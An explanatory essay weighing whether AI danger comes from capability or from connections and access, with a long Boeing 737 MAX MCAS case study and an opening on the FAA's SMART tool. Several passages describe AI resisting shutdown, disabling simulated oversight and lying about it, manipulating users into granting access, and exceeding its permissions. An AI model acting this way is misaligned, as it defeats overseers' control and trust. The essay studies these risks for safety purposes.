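# Whether AI danger comes from a system's capabilities or from what it is connected to

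## The two views and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that normally takes human intelligence, such as reading an X-ray or drafting a letter. Some do a single job, while others do many. The large language models behind products like ChatGPT learn from large amounts of text and can then write, translate and program. Developers increasingly turn these models into agents, which carry out a task over many steps by running code, browsing the web or operating other software. AI has led to accidents and deliberate misuse, and some people worry that a future system could escape human control entirely.

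Researchers disagree about what makes AI dangerous. The connection view is that danger depends mainly on what people connect a system to and what they let it do there. For example, a chess program harms nobody however well it plays, while a much simpler program that controls a missile battery could kill many people. The capability view is that growth in capability creates danger even when people haven't connected the system to anything dangerous. A capable enough system might reach things nobody had connected it to, act through the people who talk to it, or prove so useful that its owners keep giving it more access.

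If the connection view is right, hospital managers, air forces and database administrators make the most important decisions, and a new model with better test scores matters little on its own. If the capability view is right, safeguards have to be in place before a model leaves the laboratory, and a careful hospital manager is only a partial defence.

To some extent the split follows professional lines. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two traditions. Downstream safety is the paper's term for ordinary safety engineering, which grew out of the risks of spaceflight and military equipment around 1950. Engineers start from a hazard in a particular use, such as a wrong dosage rate on a syringe pump, work back to the faults that could cause it, such as a sticking valve, and add controls until the risk is acceptable. In upstream safety, developers of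 the most advanced AI models test what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon, before anyone knows where it will be used. The paper illustrates the downstream approach with a humanoid robot that needs different controls in different settings. In a care home it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the control that matters is a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they come near.

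### Six terms and one example

Words like "powerful" don't distinguish between the two views, since a powerful system might be a highly capable one or one connected to something important. Two recent documents offer more precise terms. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote for officials who have to prepare for loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The two documents agree on most of the terms. The example of a family doctor's practice that uses an AI assistant to book appointments will show how the terms differ from one another.

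Capability is what a system can do under good conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Stix and colleagues define it as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and enough resources, and they note that this may be very different from what it can do in realistic conditions. Bengio and colleagues define it a little more loosely, as the tasks something can perform and how competently, in specific conditions. The model behind the booking assistant can perhaps interpret a blood test, write Portuguese and find flaws in computer code. These abilities count as capabilities even though the practice uses almost none of them.

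Propensity is what a system tends to do when it is free to choose. If a patient rings with an urgent complaint when the diary is full, the assistant could bump another patient, tell the caller to try tomorrow, or ask the receptionist. Its propensity is whichever of these it usually does. Reliability is how consistently a system does correctly what it is able to do. An assistant that books the wrong Mrs Jones one time in fifty can book appointments and has no inclination to do harm, but its mistakes still send people home untreated.

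The deployment context combines the use case with the environment. Here the use case is booking and the environment is a medical practice. If the doctors used the same assistant only to summarise journal articles, the risk would drop even though the environment stayed the same. Stix and colleagues compare two military uses of software, transliterating archival documents and taking part in targeting, and count only the targeting as high-stakes.

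An affordance is a resource or opportunity for action available to a system. Bengio and colleagues call this "access". The assistant's affordances are a login to the diary and an email account. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way. The assistant may move appointments but not delete them, and may read prescriptions but not issue them. A system can have an affordance without the matching permission, or the permission without the affordance. As Stix and colleagues point out, a system may be able to open a social media site without permission to post there, or have permission to post but no way to reach the site.

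Permissions that look identical on paper can also differ in how strongly they are enforced. If the practice writes "do not delete appointments" in the assistant's instructions but the login still allows deletion, the rule depends on the assistant's propensity and reliability. If the diary software blocks deletion, the rule holds whatever the assistant does.

Criticality is how much depends on the system or process that the AI acts on. Moving a chemotherapy session could seriously harm the patient, while moving a travel vaccination is a nuisance, even though the login, permission and program are the same in both cases.

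A connection is any route by which a system's output changes something in the world. It may be a control line, a tool, an account or, less obviously, a person who acts on the system's advice. If the practice takes away the assistant's login, the assistant can only suggest changes, which the receptionist then makes or rejects. This puts a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the output before it takes effect. The connection is still there but narrower, and how narrow depends on how often the receptionist rejects the suggestions.

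Stix and colleagues divide these factors into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. Capability and propensity are intrinsic because they belong to the system. The extrinsic factors belong to its surroundings and consist of affordances, permissions and deployment context, in which they include criticality. The connection view attributes most of the danger to the extrinsic factors. The capability view is harder to place because its defenders think the intrinsic factors can change the extrinsic ones.

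### The connection view in its own words

The connection view is older than language models. In 1983 the Reagan administration proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, in which satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch and lasers would destroy the missiles in flight. The sequence had to run within seconds, too fast for any person to approve it. Many computer scientists objected that the most likely outcome was a false alarm that would start the nuclear war the system was meant to prevent. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, and people had averted disaster by disbelieving the warnings.

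People who reason this way think the danger is a machine too dumb for its job. They blame the people who overestimate it. When a program beats the world's best Go players, its owners assume it is clever in general and trust it outside the one thing it does well. If this is how the harm happens, a more capable system in the same job should be safer, because a better detector can tell geese from missiles. The argument is weaker as a forecast than as a warning, because it draws on programs that could only play a board game, and current models can do much more. Still, Bengio and colleagues described performance as "jagged" in February 2026, with leading systems excelling at hard tasks and failing at some that look simple, so the risk of misplaced trust remains.

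Timothy B. Lee gave the name "physicalism" to another version of the view in a May 2023 article that Slate co-published with the newsletter Understanding AI. He sees no reason to doubt that computers will match and perhaps surpass humans at cognitive tasks, and he finds it plausible that AI systems will speed up the design of further AI systems. But he rejects the idea that intelligence alone would give a rogue AI control of the world, because control takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and the AI would begin with none of them.

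Lee's test case is the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission could make a new kind of weapon. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it, and the project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. When the bombs were ready in 1945, President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use them. Lee thinks a superintelligent machine with an idea for a weapon would likewise need help to build it and would struggle to keep control of it afterwards.

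Lee doubts that an AI could talk people into helping it. People trust old friends more than strangers, and conversation in person persuades better than email. An AI might trick some gullible people out of money or confidential information, but it would need co-conspirators who work with it for months or years and keep the secret from their families, and he finds it hard to imagine a program inspiring such loyalty. So he recommends protecting power plants and factories from hacking, and going slowly with self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones, any of which could later give an AI the physical means it lacks.

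The Szilard story supports Lee on one point and counts against him on another. Szilard lost control of his idea, and a machine in his position probably would too, which is a decent answer to anyone who fears a machine ruling the world. But people did build the bomb and drop it, and a letter in 1939 helped start that process. The story therefore also supports the worry that a capable mind can start something terrible without being able to carry it out itself.

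Lee writes about takeover. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the connection view to misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology (then called AI Snake Oil). They argue that, with a few exceptions, no one can say whether a model is safe until someone specifies where and how people will use it.

Their clearest example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software. A phishing email may say that a deadline is close and ask the reader to click a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the linked page, which the attacker never has to show to the model that writes the email. A model could therefore refuse all phishing requests only by refusing to write emails. Disinformation works similarly, since a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the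 misleading frame afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which have been improving for a couple of decades.

The argument is strong within its scope, which its authors define fairly carefully. They write mainly about misuse. They think the reasoning also applies to many other failures, including accidents, but "less strongly", and they list exceptions even within misuse, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They still want developers to measure capability. They want red teams, the testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses, to look for early signs that models can automate something like a whole cyberattack, so that defenders can prepare. The phishing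 case also involves a person who supplies the bad purpose and hides it from the model. If there is no such person and an agent chooses its own steps, lack of context no longer limits the model, because the agent can gather the context itself.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, answered Narayanan and Kapoor within weeks. Cullen O'Keefe credits them with several important points but rejects their blanket conclusion. He argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the deployment, and that it takes skill to tell which. Since Narayanan and Kapoor already allow exceptions, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The reply also brings out a distinction that the original essay blurs, between where a danger comes from and where it is easiest to stop, which may be different places.

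In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" widened the argument from misuse to the whole effect of AI on society. In a later restatement in their newsletter, which they renamed after the essay, they describe a long causal chain between a gain in capability and its effect on society. They argue that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, so people can act at many points along the chain, and the speed of technical progress matters less than it seems to. They say this would remain true even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it, and a better technical design does not remove them. They add "(and should be)" to the claim that these limits are external, so they are also recommending that people keep limits they could choose to drop.

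### The capability view and its three routes

The best-known defenders of the capability view suspect that greater intelligence tends to bring power. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Lee reports in Slate that Hinton said there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. This observation about animals and people doesn't explain how an AI would escape human control. The literature contains at least three explanations, which rest on quite different assumptions.

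One is that the system makes its own connections. In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Stuart Russell derives this from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He argues that people cannot specify an objective completely and correctly. A machine cannot achieve its objective if someone turns it off, so a sufficiently intelligent one will foresee this and take steps to prevent it. It would do this without any fear of death or wish for power, because staying on is useful for nearly every purpose. It would acquire resources for the same reason.

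Russell also rejects the hope that a very intelligent machine would work out for itself what goals it ought to have. He relies on the orthogonality thesis of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the modern debate. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

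This route requires a system that behaves like an optimiser with a persistent objective, which is a claim about propensity. The system must also be capable enough to find a way past its safeguards, and it needs at least one affordance to start from and a flaw somewhere beyond it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that resources and continued operation could be useful to a system for other ends. They deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power, saying that this depends on the system and its constraints. The experimental evidence is suggestive but artificial. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems could not keep up the long autonomous operation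 that loss of control would need. That judgement predates the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which AI agents reached an outside company's systems.

Another route is for the machine to persuade or trick people into doing what it cannot do itself. Lee quotes Bostrom's phrase for this ability, a "social manipulation superpower." This route assumes that a system could be much better at persuasion than the people around its targets, and that someone with useful access would listen. Narayanan and Kapoor predict instead that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. Persuasion is one of two areas, along with forecasting, in which they make a concrete prediction. Researchers have since begun to compare AI directly with skilled human persuaders.

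Lee's requirement of loyal co-conspirators is right for a takeover but too strict for most other harm. The assistant in the medical practice would only need one receptionist to believe a plausible message and type in a password, even if she never knew she had helped. Stix and colleagues advise anyone granting an affordance or a permission to account for the possibility that future systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting more.

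In the remaining route, people connect the system themselves because it is useful, so it doesn't need to escape or manipulate anyone. The more capable it becomes, the more they lose by keeping it away from important work, and rivals who hold back less gain an advantage. Bengio and colleagues list the pressures as economic incentives, strategic competition and the expectation that early adopters will keep their lead. They also note that deployers may cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to build, such as narrow permissions. This route is the hardest of the three to dismiss because it assumes only that capability makes access profitable and that competition makes people less cautious.

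This is also the route that both sides can claim. A defender of the connection view can say that people made the connection and could have declined to. A defender of the capability view can answer that they made it because the system had become so capable. Both statements can be true of the same event. The route is a problem for Lee's physicalism, though, because he advises going slowly with autonomous machines and the route explains why people might not. It also doesn't explain every dangerous connection, since people have given authority to very simple programs too.

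### Why Apollo Research acts on connections

Stix and colleagues offer a useful test of how far the two views conflict, because they expect capability to become dangerous but base their recommendations on connections. They write that a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be "intuitive and ideal", but they chose connections because they think officials could not use such a framework today. In their view, researchers disagree about too much of what it would have to contain.

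There is no agreed list of the capabilities that loss of control requires. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both list deception, self-replication, AI research and a system's awareness of its own situation. The *Report* adds others, such as persuasion and offensive hacking, while several of the code's entries are behaviours rather than capabilities, such as resisting changes to one's goals. Even where the lists agree on a capability, researchers differ over which of its parts are essential. For example, some think an AI that survives on its own must be able to copy itself to new machines to be dangerous, while others do not.

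No one knows how much of a capability is too much. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. For AI research, Anthropic had set one of its thresholds at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind set one at AI progress accelerating substantially beyond its historical rate. These thresholds measure different things, and neither company derived its threshold from loss of control. Capabilities can also combine, so a system might fall below the thresholds for both deception and hacking and still be dangerous because it has a fair amount of each. Thresholds set for one capability at a time would usually miss that.

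Connections are easier to regulate than capabilities. An official who cannot say how much deception is too much can still ask whether an assistant needs an email account. Stix and colleagues recommend listing what each affordance would make possible and granting only those a task needs, in line with the principle of least privilege, an established rule in computer security. They also recommend reviewing how a failure could spread from one connected system to others. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

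This is evidence that people can see and change a system's connections, but not that those connections cause more of the danger. Stix and colleagues say the advice may stop working for two reasons, both of which match routes of the capability view. First, limits on access also limit usefulness, so pressure to lift them will grow as systems improve. Second, a far more advanced system might persuade people to lift the limits, or get around them in a way nobody has foreseen.

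They therefore expect capability and access to grow together until society reaches what they call a state of vulnerability. In that state, a system has, or could acquire, enough capability and access to cause loss of control as soon as something triggers it. People may bring this about by giving advanced systems critical roles and broad permissions because they make wrong assumptions, want the benefits or fear falling behind. A system may also bring it about by exploiting a weakness to gain resources nobody meant it to have. The trigger could be misalignment, where a system's goals differ from what people intended, or an ordinary malfunction of the kind all software has.

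From there Stix and colleagues reason that loss of control is very likely to happen eventually, since nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction over its whole working life. That conclusion seems premature. Most malfunctions, even in important places, are stupid errors with local effects. A malfunction would lead to loss of control only if it were of a particular kind and also defeated whatever containment existed. Stix and colleagues give no probability for either condition and say that they offer no quantitative estimate. They also think layered safeguards might hold the danger off. The objection does not undermine the narrower claim that access will tend to follow capability, which rests on incentives anyone can observe.

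Whether the growth of access is dangerous depends partly on whether safeguards grow with it. Sienicki and Sienicki write this as a gap between two quantities that change over time, the consequential capability of AI systems and society's capacity to control them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

If capability rises faster than control, the gap widens. They caution that little follows from this, because neither quantity has an agreed unit, a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. The formula is therefore shorthand, but it summarizes the disagreement. The capability view expects capability to outrun control, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have enough opportunities along the way to keep up.

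### Strong forms and weak forms

Each view has a strong form, that only its factor matters, and a weak form, that its factor matters more. Let D(s, k) be the expected harm from a system s with a set of connections k. On the strong connection view, D depends only on k, so replacing the system with any other while keeping the same connections leaves the danger unchanged. On the strong capability view, D depends only on s, so removing the connections of a sufficiently capable system does not reduce the danger.

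Hardly anyone defends the strong connection view when pressed. Narayanan and Kapoor write that safety depends "to a large extent" on context, which is the weak form. The argument about dumb machines contradicts the strong form, since it implies that a better machine in the same role would do less harm. Russell comes closest to the strong capability view when he claims that nobody could simply switch off a superintelligent machine, but that extreme case may tell us little about a booking assistant. Sienicki and Sienicki reject the idea that more capability simply means more danger. They consider a combination of an autonomous system's properties, including autonomy, access and persistence, and point out that a limited system can be hard to control if people deploy it widely enough or connect it to important decisions.

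In their weak forms the two views are compatible, and which one fits may vary from case to case. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe assessing risk by sorting an AI system's features into capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and areas of impact, then asking how each could act as a bottleneck. If a system could do great damage but has no route to anything important, the bottleneck is its connections, and making it more capable may change little. The next model may make a large difference, however, where a system already has access that it lacks the skill to exploit. The same method treats competence and incompetence as separate sources of hazard, so a more capable system need not be more dangerous, nor a more dangerous one more capable.

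McDermid and colleagues suggest how a capability can matter even to engineers who judge everything by its context. They liken the dangerous capabilities on Google DeepMind's list to what their profession calls particular risks. The textbook example is an aircraft engine that bursts out of its casing. Fragments from that one component can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines that the designers had kept separate. If some AI capabilities are like that, a list of intended connections will understate the danger, because the damage spreads beyond those connections.

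### The two comparisons

Two comparisons can test the views on actual cases. The first keeps the connections and changes the system. In the medical practice, a cruder or more capable assistant would take over the bookings with the same diary login, permissions and patients. If much the same harm would still have happened, the connection explains most of it. If the harm depends on the system, it matters whether a more capable one would reduce or increase it. A better assistant might stop confusing two patients with the same surname, but it might also notice that the diary password opens the prescribing software.

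The other comparison keeps the system and removes connections. The practice withdraws the assistant's login, sets the diary software to refuse deletions, or requires the receptionist to approve the assistant's changes to the diary. If the harm stops, it depended on the connection. If it continues, either the system found another way to cause it or the harm was happening through people all along. In the second case, the receptionist's approval was one of the steps that led to the harm, not a safeguard against it.

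Sometimes the harm is absent in both comparisons, just as a fire needs both a spark and fuel. It is then more useful to ask which factor someone could have changed with reasonable effort, and which is likely to recur elsewhere, than to ask which was the real cause.

The phrase "same connections" also needs care because, on the capability view, a system's connections do not stay the same. An assistant that finds a password in an old email has more connections in the evening than it had in the morning. If the comparison held that password constant, it would exclude the effect it is supposed to detect. The comparison has to fix only the connections that people deliberately made at the start and leave the system free to add to them. Even then, a comparison at a single moment will miss the slower route, in which the practice hands prescriptions over to the system two years later because the bookings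 have gone so well. To catch that, one also has to ask why people made each connection and whether they would have made it for a less capable system.

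## The Boeing 737 MAX: a simple program with authority over an aircraft's tail

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after a small program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed their noses down. MCAS is a control law, a fixed rule that turns a few sensor readings into a command. It does not learn or plan, and it is not AI. The 737 MAX is therefore the clearest evidence for the view that danger comes from what a system is connected to, because the program's intelligence cannot explain the deaths.

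Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines are larger than those of the previous model, the 737 NG, and sit higher and farther forward. The US aviation regulator's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that this makes the pilot's control column feel lighter than the rules allow in a few unusual situations. One is the approach to a stall, in which the wing meets the air too steeply and loses lift. MCAS restored the heavier feel by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tended to drop and the pilot had to pull harder. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, Boeing also added MCAS because it wanted the MAX to handle so much like the NG that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

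### How a false reading moved the tail

MCAS depended on the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. A vane on each side of the fuselage swings with the airflow and measures this angle. The MAX also has two flight control computers, but only one of them ran MCAS on any given flight, and it read only the vane on its own side. The original version worked like this:

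1. The pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up, and the measured angle rises above a threshold that depends on speed.
2. MCAS tilts the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second to push the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed and by less at high speed.
3. If the angle falls again, MCAS returns the stabiliser to where it was. If a pilot presses the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser, MCAS stops and resets.
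4. Five seconds after a reset, if the measured angle is still high, MCAS issues a new command, starting from wherever the stabiliser now is.

When the angle really is too high, this sequence ends because the reading falls as the nose drops. A broken sensor keeps giving a high reading whatever the aircraft does, so the commands continue. Boeing's engineers had assumed that pilots would use the switches to bring the aircraft fully back into balance each time. A pilot who corrected only part of the movement began the next cycle with the aircraft further out of balance.

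MCAS did not need a pilot's approval to act. Pilots could only undo a command after MCAS had given it, and undoing it with the trim switches allowed MCAS to give another. On other 737s, pulling back on the column stops the stabiliser from pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled this older protection whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back.

The program's authority grew during design. When Boeing first assessed the hazard in late 2012, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing decided to raise the limit to 2.5 degrees, because flight tests had shown that the aircraft needed more movement at low speed. The stabiliser can travel only 4.2 degrees nose-down. According to KNKT, two uncorrected cycles at the new limit were enough to reach the end of that range. At the old limit it would have taken seven. The limit applied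 to each command, but nothing limited the number of commands, so the program could use the whole range.

Boeing's safety assessment had classed an unwanted activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and Boeing kept that rating after it raised the limit. A "major" rating didn't require a second sensor or a detailed analysis of how single faults could cause the problem. Boeing's documents record that the new low-speed case scored only "minor" in the simulator, but KNKT found that the tests had never let the stabiliser move the full 2.5 degrees. The tests also left out the false sensor reading and the other alarms it would set off. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to trim it out. Boeing did not put the higher limit into its main safety document for the stabiliser,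 so the FAA's specialists may not have known about it.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. A repair shop had calibrated the sensor wrongly, and it read about 21 degrees too high. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, MCAS activated 12 times before the crew used two cutout switches to remove power from the stabiliser's motor, a remedy that took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find. They flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. Their entry in the aircraft's log left out much of what had happened.

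The next morning the same aircraft took off with another crew as Lion Air Flight 610. The captain's control column began to shake, which is the warning for a stall, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS started. The captain kept the aircraft under control with the trim switches, but then handed over to the first officer without explaining how much correction it needed. When MCAS next activated, it moved the stabiliser two degrees in eight seconds, and the first officer reversed only 0.2 degrees of that. After several more cycles he was pulling on the column with 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that regulations allow, and the aircraft was still descending. All 189 people on board died.

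Neither pilot knew that MCAS existed. Boeing, with the FAA's agreement, had left it out of the manuals and training, reasoning that it ran in the background and crews would not normally encounter it. The cockpit should also have displayed a warning that the two sensors disagreed, but the display software wrongly linked this warning to an optional gauge. Lion Air, like about 80% of airlines, had not chosen the gauge.

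On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off one of the sensors. The false readings set off MCAS, which again pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the ground.

Investigators still disagree about the pilots' part in the second crash. The Ethiopian investigators named the repeated MCAS commands, set off by a false reading, as the single probable cause, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. The NTSB wanted to add the crew's inadequate use of the trim switches and engine thrust, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. The NTSB also pointed out that Boeing had sent information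 about MCAS to every MAX operator four months before this crash. The dispute matters much more for assigning blame than for identifying where the danger came from, because both sides accept that MCAS's commands were a cause. Even if better piloting could have saved the aircraft, the design still depended on pilots solving a confusing problem within minutes.

### Leveson and the safety of whole systems

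In both crashes, MCAS received a high reading and moved the tail, as its designers had specified. It was highly reliable in the previous section's sense, which makes the crashes hard to explain as a software failure.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a theory that covers accidents of this kind. In her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who operate, manage and regulate it, and that engineers cannot assess it by inspecting one component. Engineers had traditionally explained accidents as chains of failures and tried to prevent them by making each part more reliable. Leveson objects that parts can cause an accident in combination even when each works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The jolt of its legs unfolding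 probably triggered the touchdown sensors. The software then shut down the engines, as specified for a landing, while the spacecraft was still high above the ground.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of a system has to keep the level below it within limits, and accidents happen when a necessary limit is missing or nobody enforces it. The 737 MAX needed a limit on automatic trim so that it could never put the aircraft too far out of balance for pilots to hold with the column. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that the trim would stay within this limit, but nothing in the aircraft enforced it.

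The repair shop, the airline and the FAA also missed chances to catch the problem. KNKT found that the repair shop had no written instructions for its calibration equipment and that an FAA office had accepted the equipment anyway. The engineer in Denpasar did not record the values from his test of the new sensor.

The MAX is not a pure example of Leveson's point, because a sensor was faulty in each crash. But such faults were familiar. Boeing counted 25 stall warnings around take-off on 737s over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, most of them due to bad angle-of-attack readings. A bad reading on the older models, which had no MCAS, could shake the control column and confuse the crew, but on the MAX it could also cause MCAS to move the tail.

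Leveson's work partly supports the connection view. She shows why a component that passes every test on its own may be dangerous in an aircraft. However, her "whole system" includes the software's behaviour as well as its wiring, so her theory does not imply that the software's abilities are unimportant.

### The changes before the aircraft flew again

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020. Most of the required changes either limited what MCAS could do or made it better at detecting faults.

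| Change | What it does | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| One activation for each high-angle event | Ends the repetition; the trim switches no longer reset MCAS | Less authority |
| Limit on total stabiliser movement | Turns MCAS off while pilots can still hold the nose up with the column alone | Less authority |
| Comparison of the two sensors | Turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time | Better detection |
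| Filter on the sensor readings | Reduces the effect of a reading that swings up and down | Better detection |
| Cross-check between the two computers | Blocks wrong trim commands from a faulty computer | Better detection |
| Sensor-disagreement warning on every aircraft, eight new or revised checklists, new training | Helps pilots recognise the problem and respond | Help for the crew |
| Calibration check after repairs, sensor test on each aircraft, separated wiring | Makes the original fault less likely | Maintenance and hardware |

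The training included simulator sessions on MCAS failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*. Boeing had designed MCAS partly to avoid simulator training.

None of the changes reduced the program's inputs, and the comparison of the two sensors added one. The comparison doesn't fit neatly under either capability or connection, because it improves what MCAS can detect but protects the aircraft by taking away MCAS's authority over the tail. When the sensors disagree, MCAS cannot determine which one is wrong, so it turns itself off.

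The limits on MCAS's authority also cover cases that comparing the two sensors cannot. If one sensor's electrical circuit fails, the computers detect the failure and MCAS continues with the other sensor alone, so a false reading from that second sensor could still activate it. The FAA considers two such failures on one flight extremely improbable, but if they happened, MCAS could give only one command, of up to 2.5 degrees. A single command in the original design could be just as large, but MCAS could then repeat it.

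### Whether a more capable program would have prevented the crashes

Removing the connection stopped the harm on the flight to Jakarta the evening before the Lion Air crash. Both flights had the same aircraft, bad sensor and software, so comparing them is close to an experiment. Once the earlier crew used switches to cut power to the motor, MCAS could do nothing more. That crew had an advantage because the captain had discussed the new sensor with the engineer before take-off. This may explain why they found the switches, but the switches would have disabled MCAS for any crew.

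The result is less clear if we change the program and keep the connections. An electrical fault that kept switching on the stabiliser's motor could have done the same damage without any intelligence. But a slightly better program would probably have prevented both crashes. On the Lion Air flight, the two sensors already differed by about 21 degrees during the take-off run, nearly four times the gap at which the new software turns MCAS off. A program that subtracted one reading from the other could have caught the error.

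A more capable program might have recognized the bad reading without the second sensor. The reading implied that the aircraft was about to stall, while the other instruments showed it fairly level and flying fast. MCAS already received airspeed and pitch rate, so it had some of the evidence that the sensor was wrong.

Too little capability was therefore part of the fault, which counts against the strong connection view that replacing the program would have made no difference. It doesn't help the capability view much either, because more capability would have made the aircraft safer. The case fits the old complaint about the Strategic Defense Initiative, that the danger is a machine too dumb for its job. A defender of the capability view can fairly reply that danger may fall as a crude program becomes competent, then rise again at some much higher level of capability. MCAS is evidence only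 about the low end of that range.

People may well give other systems more access as they become more capable, but Boeing more than quadrupled MCAS's authority without making it any better at detecting sensor errors, because the aircraft needed more movement from the tail. Commercial pressure also seems to have mattered. The Congressional Research Service cites a finding that pressures over schedule, cost and production at Boeing compromised safety. A program with almost no capability can receive a great deal of authority if it solves an expensive problem.

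A fixed rule caused the two MCAS crashes, so they cannot show whether a system would go beyond the connections people gave it. MCAS could move one surface on one aircraft, and it had no means of finding another route when a crew cut the power. The new limits work partly because MCAS will never look for a way around the 5.5-degree rule or persuade a pilot to turn the motor back on. A program that could do either would need a different safety case, and the crashes do not show whether limits like Boeing's would hold against it.

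## The FAA's SMART tool: AI kept apart from the controllers' systems

On 21 September 2026 the FAA, which runs US air traffic control as well as regulating aircraft, began using an AI tool to help plan flights around Washington, D.C. The tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), applies machine learning to a large amount of data but can only make suggestions. MCAS, by contrast, was crude but could act without a pilot's approval. The FAA's main defense of SMART is that it has no link to the systems controllers use. Critics in Congress reply that the FAA has not shown them that the suggestions are safe to follow.

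### Planning traffic and keeping aircraft apart

Air traffic control includes two different jobs. Controllers keep aircraft apart, which the profession calls separation. Each one watches a section of sky and tells pilots to climb, turn or slow down, often with minutes to spare. Traffic managers look hours ahead and check whether more aircraft will reach an airport or a region than its controllers can handle. If storms are going to halve an airport's landings at five o'clock, a traffic manager can hold flights on the ground elsewhere or reroute them. A controller's mistake can cause a collision, whereas a traffic manager's usually causes delay but can also leave a controller with too many aircraft at once.

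SMART is a tool for traffic managers. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* (Pope, 2026), it draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It uses these to predict where demand will exceed capacity and to suggest other routes and schedules. Phillip Buckendorf runs Air Space Intelligence (ASI), which built SMART and a similar tool for airline dispatchers. In an interview for KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, he compared SMART to a chess aid that lets managers see four or five moves ahead.

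The FAA currently closes large rectangular blocks of airspace around bad weather, but storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely fly through. The agency hopes planners can use these gaps with the help of SMART, which forecasts how the weather will affect traffic over time, according to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026).

A suggestion goes through several groups of people before it affects a flight. Pope reports that specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's national Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center passes them to the facilities that handle the affected airspace, where managers decide whether to act.

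SMART is also part of a larger project. The Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes it as an enhancement within Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which will replace a decades-old system and become the "technological backbone" of the Command Center. Managers there will use FMDS to adjust flight schedules and routes.

### Five months from contract to national use

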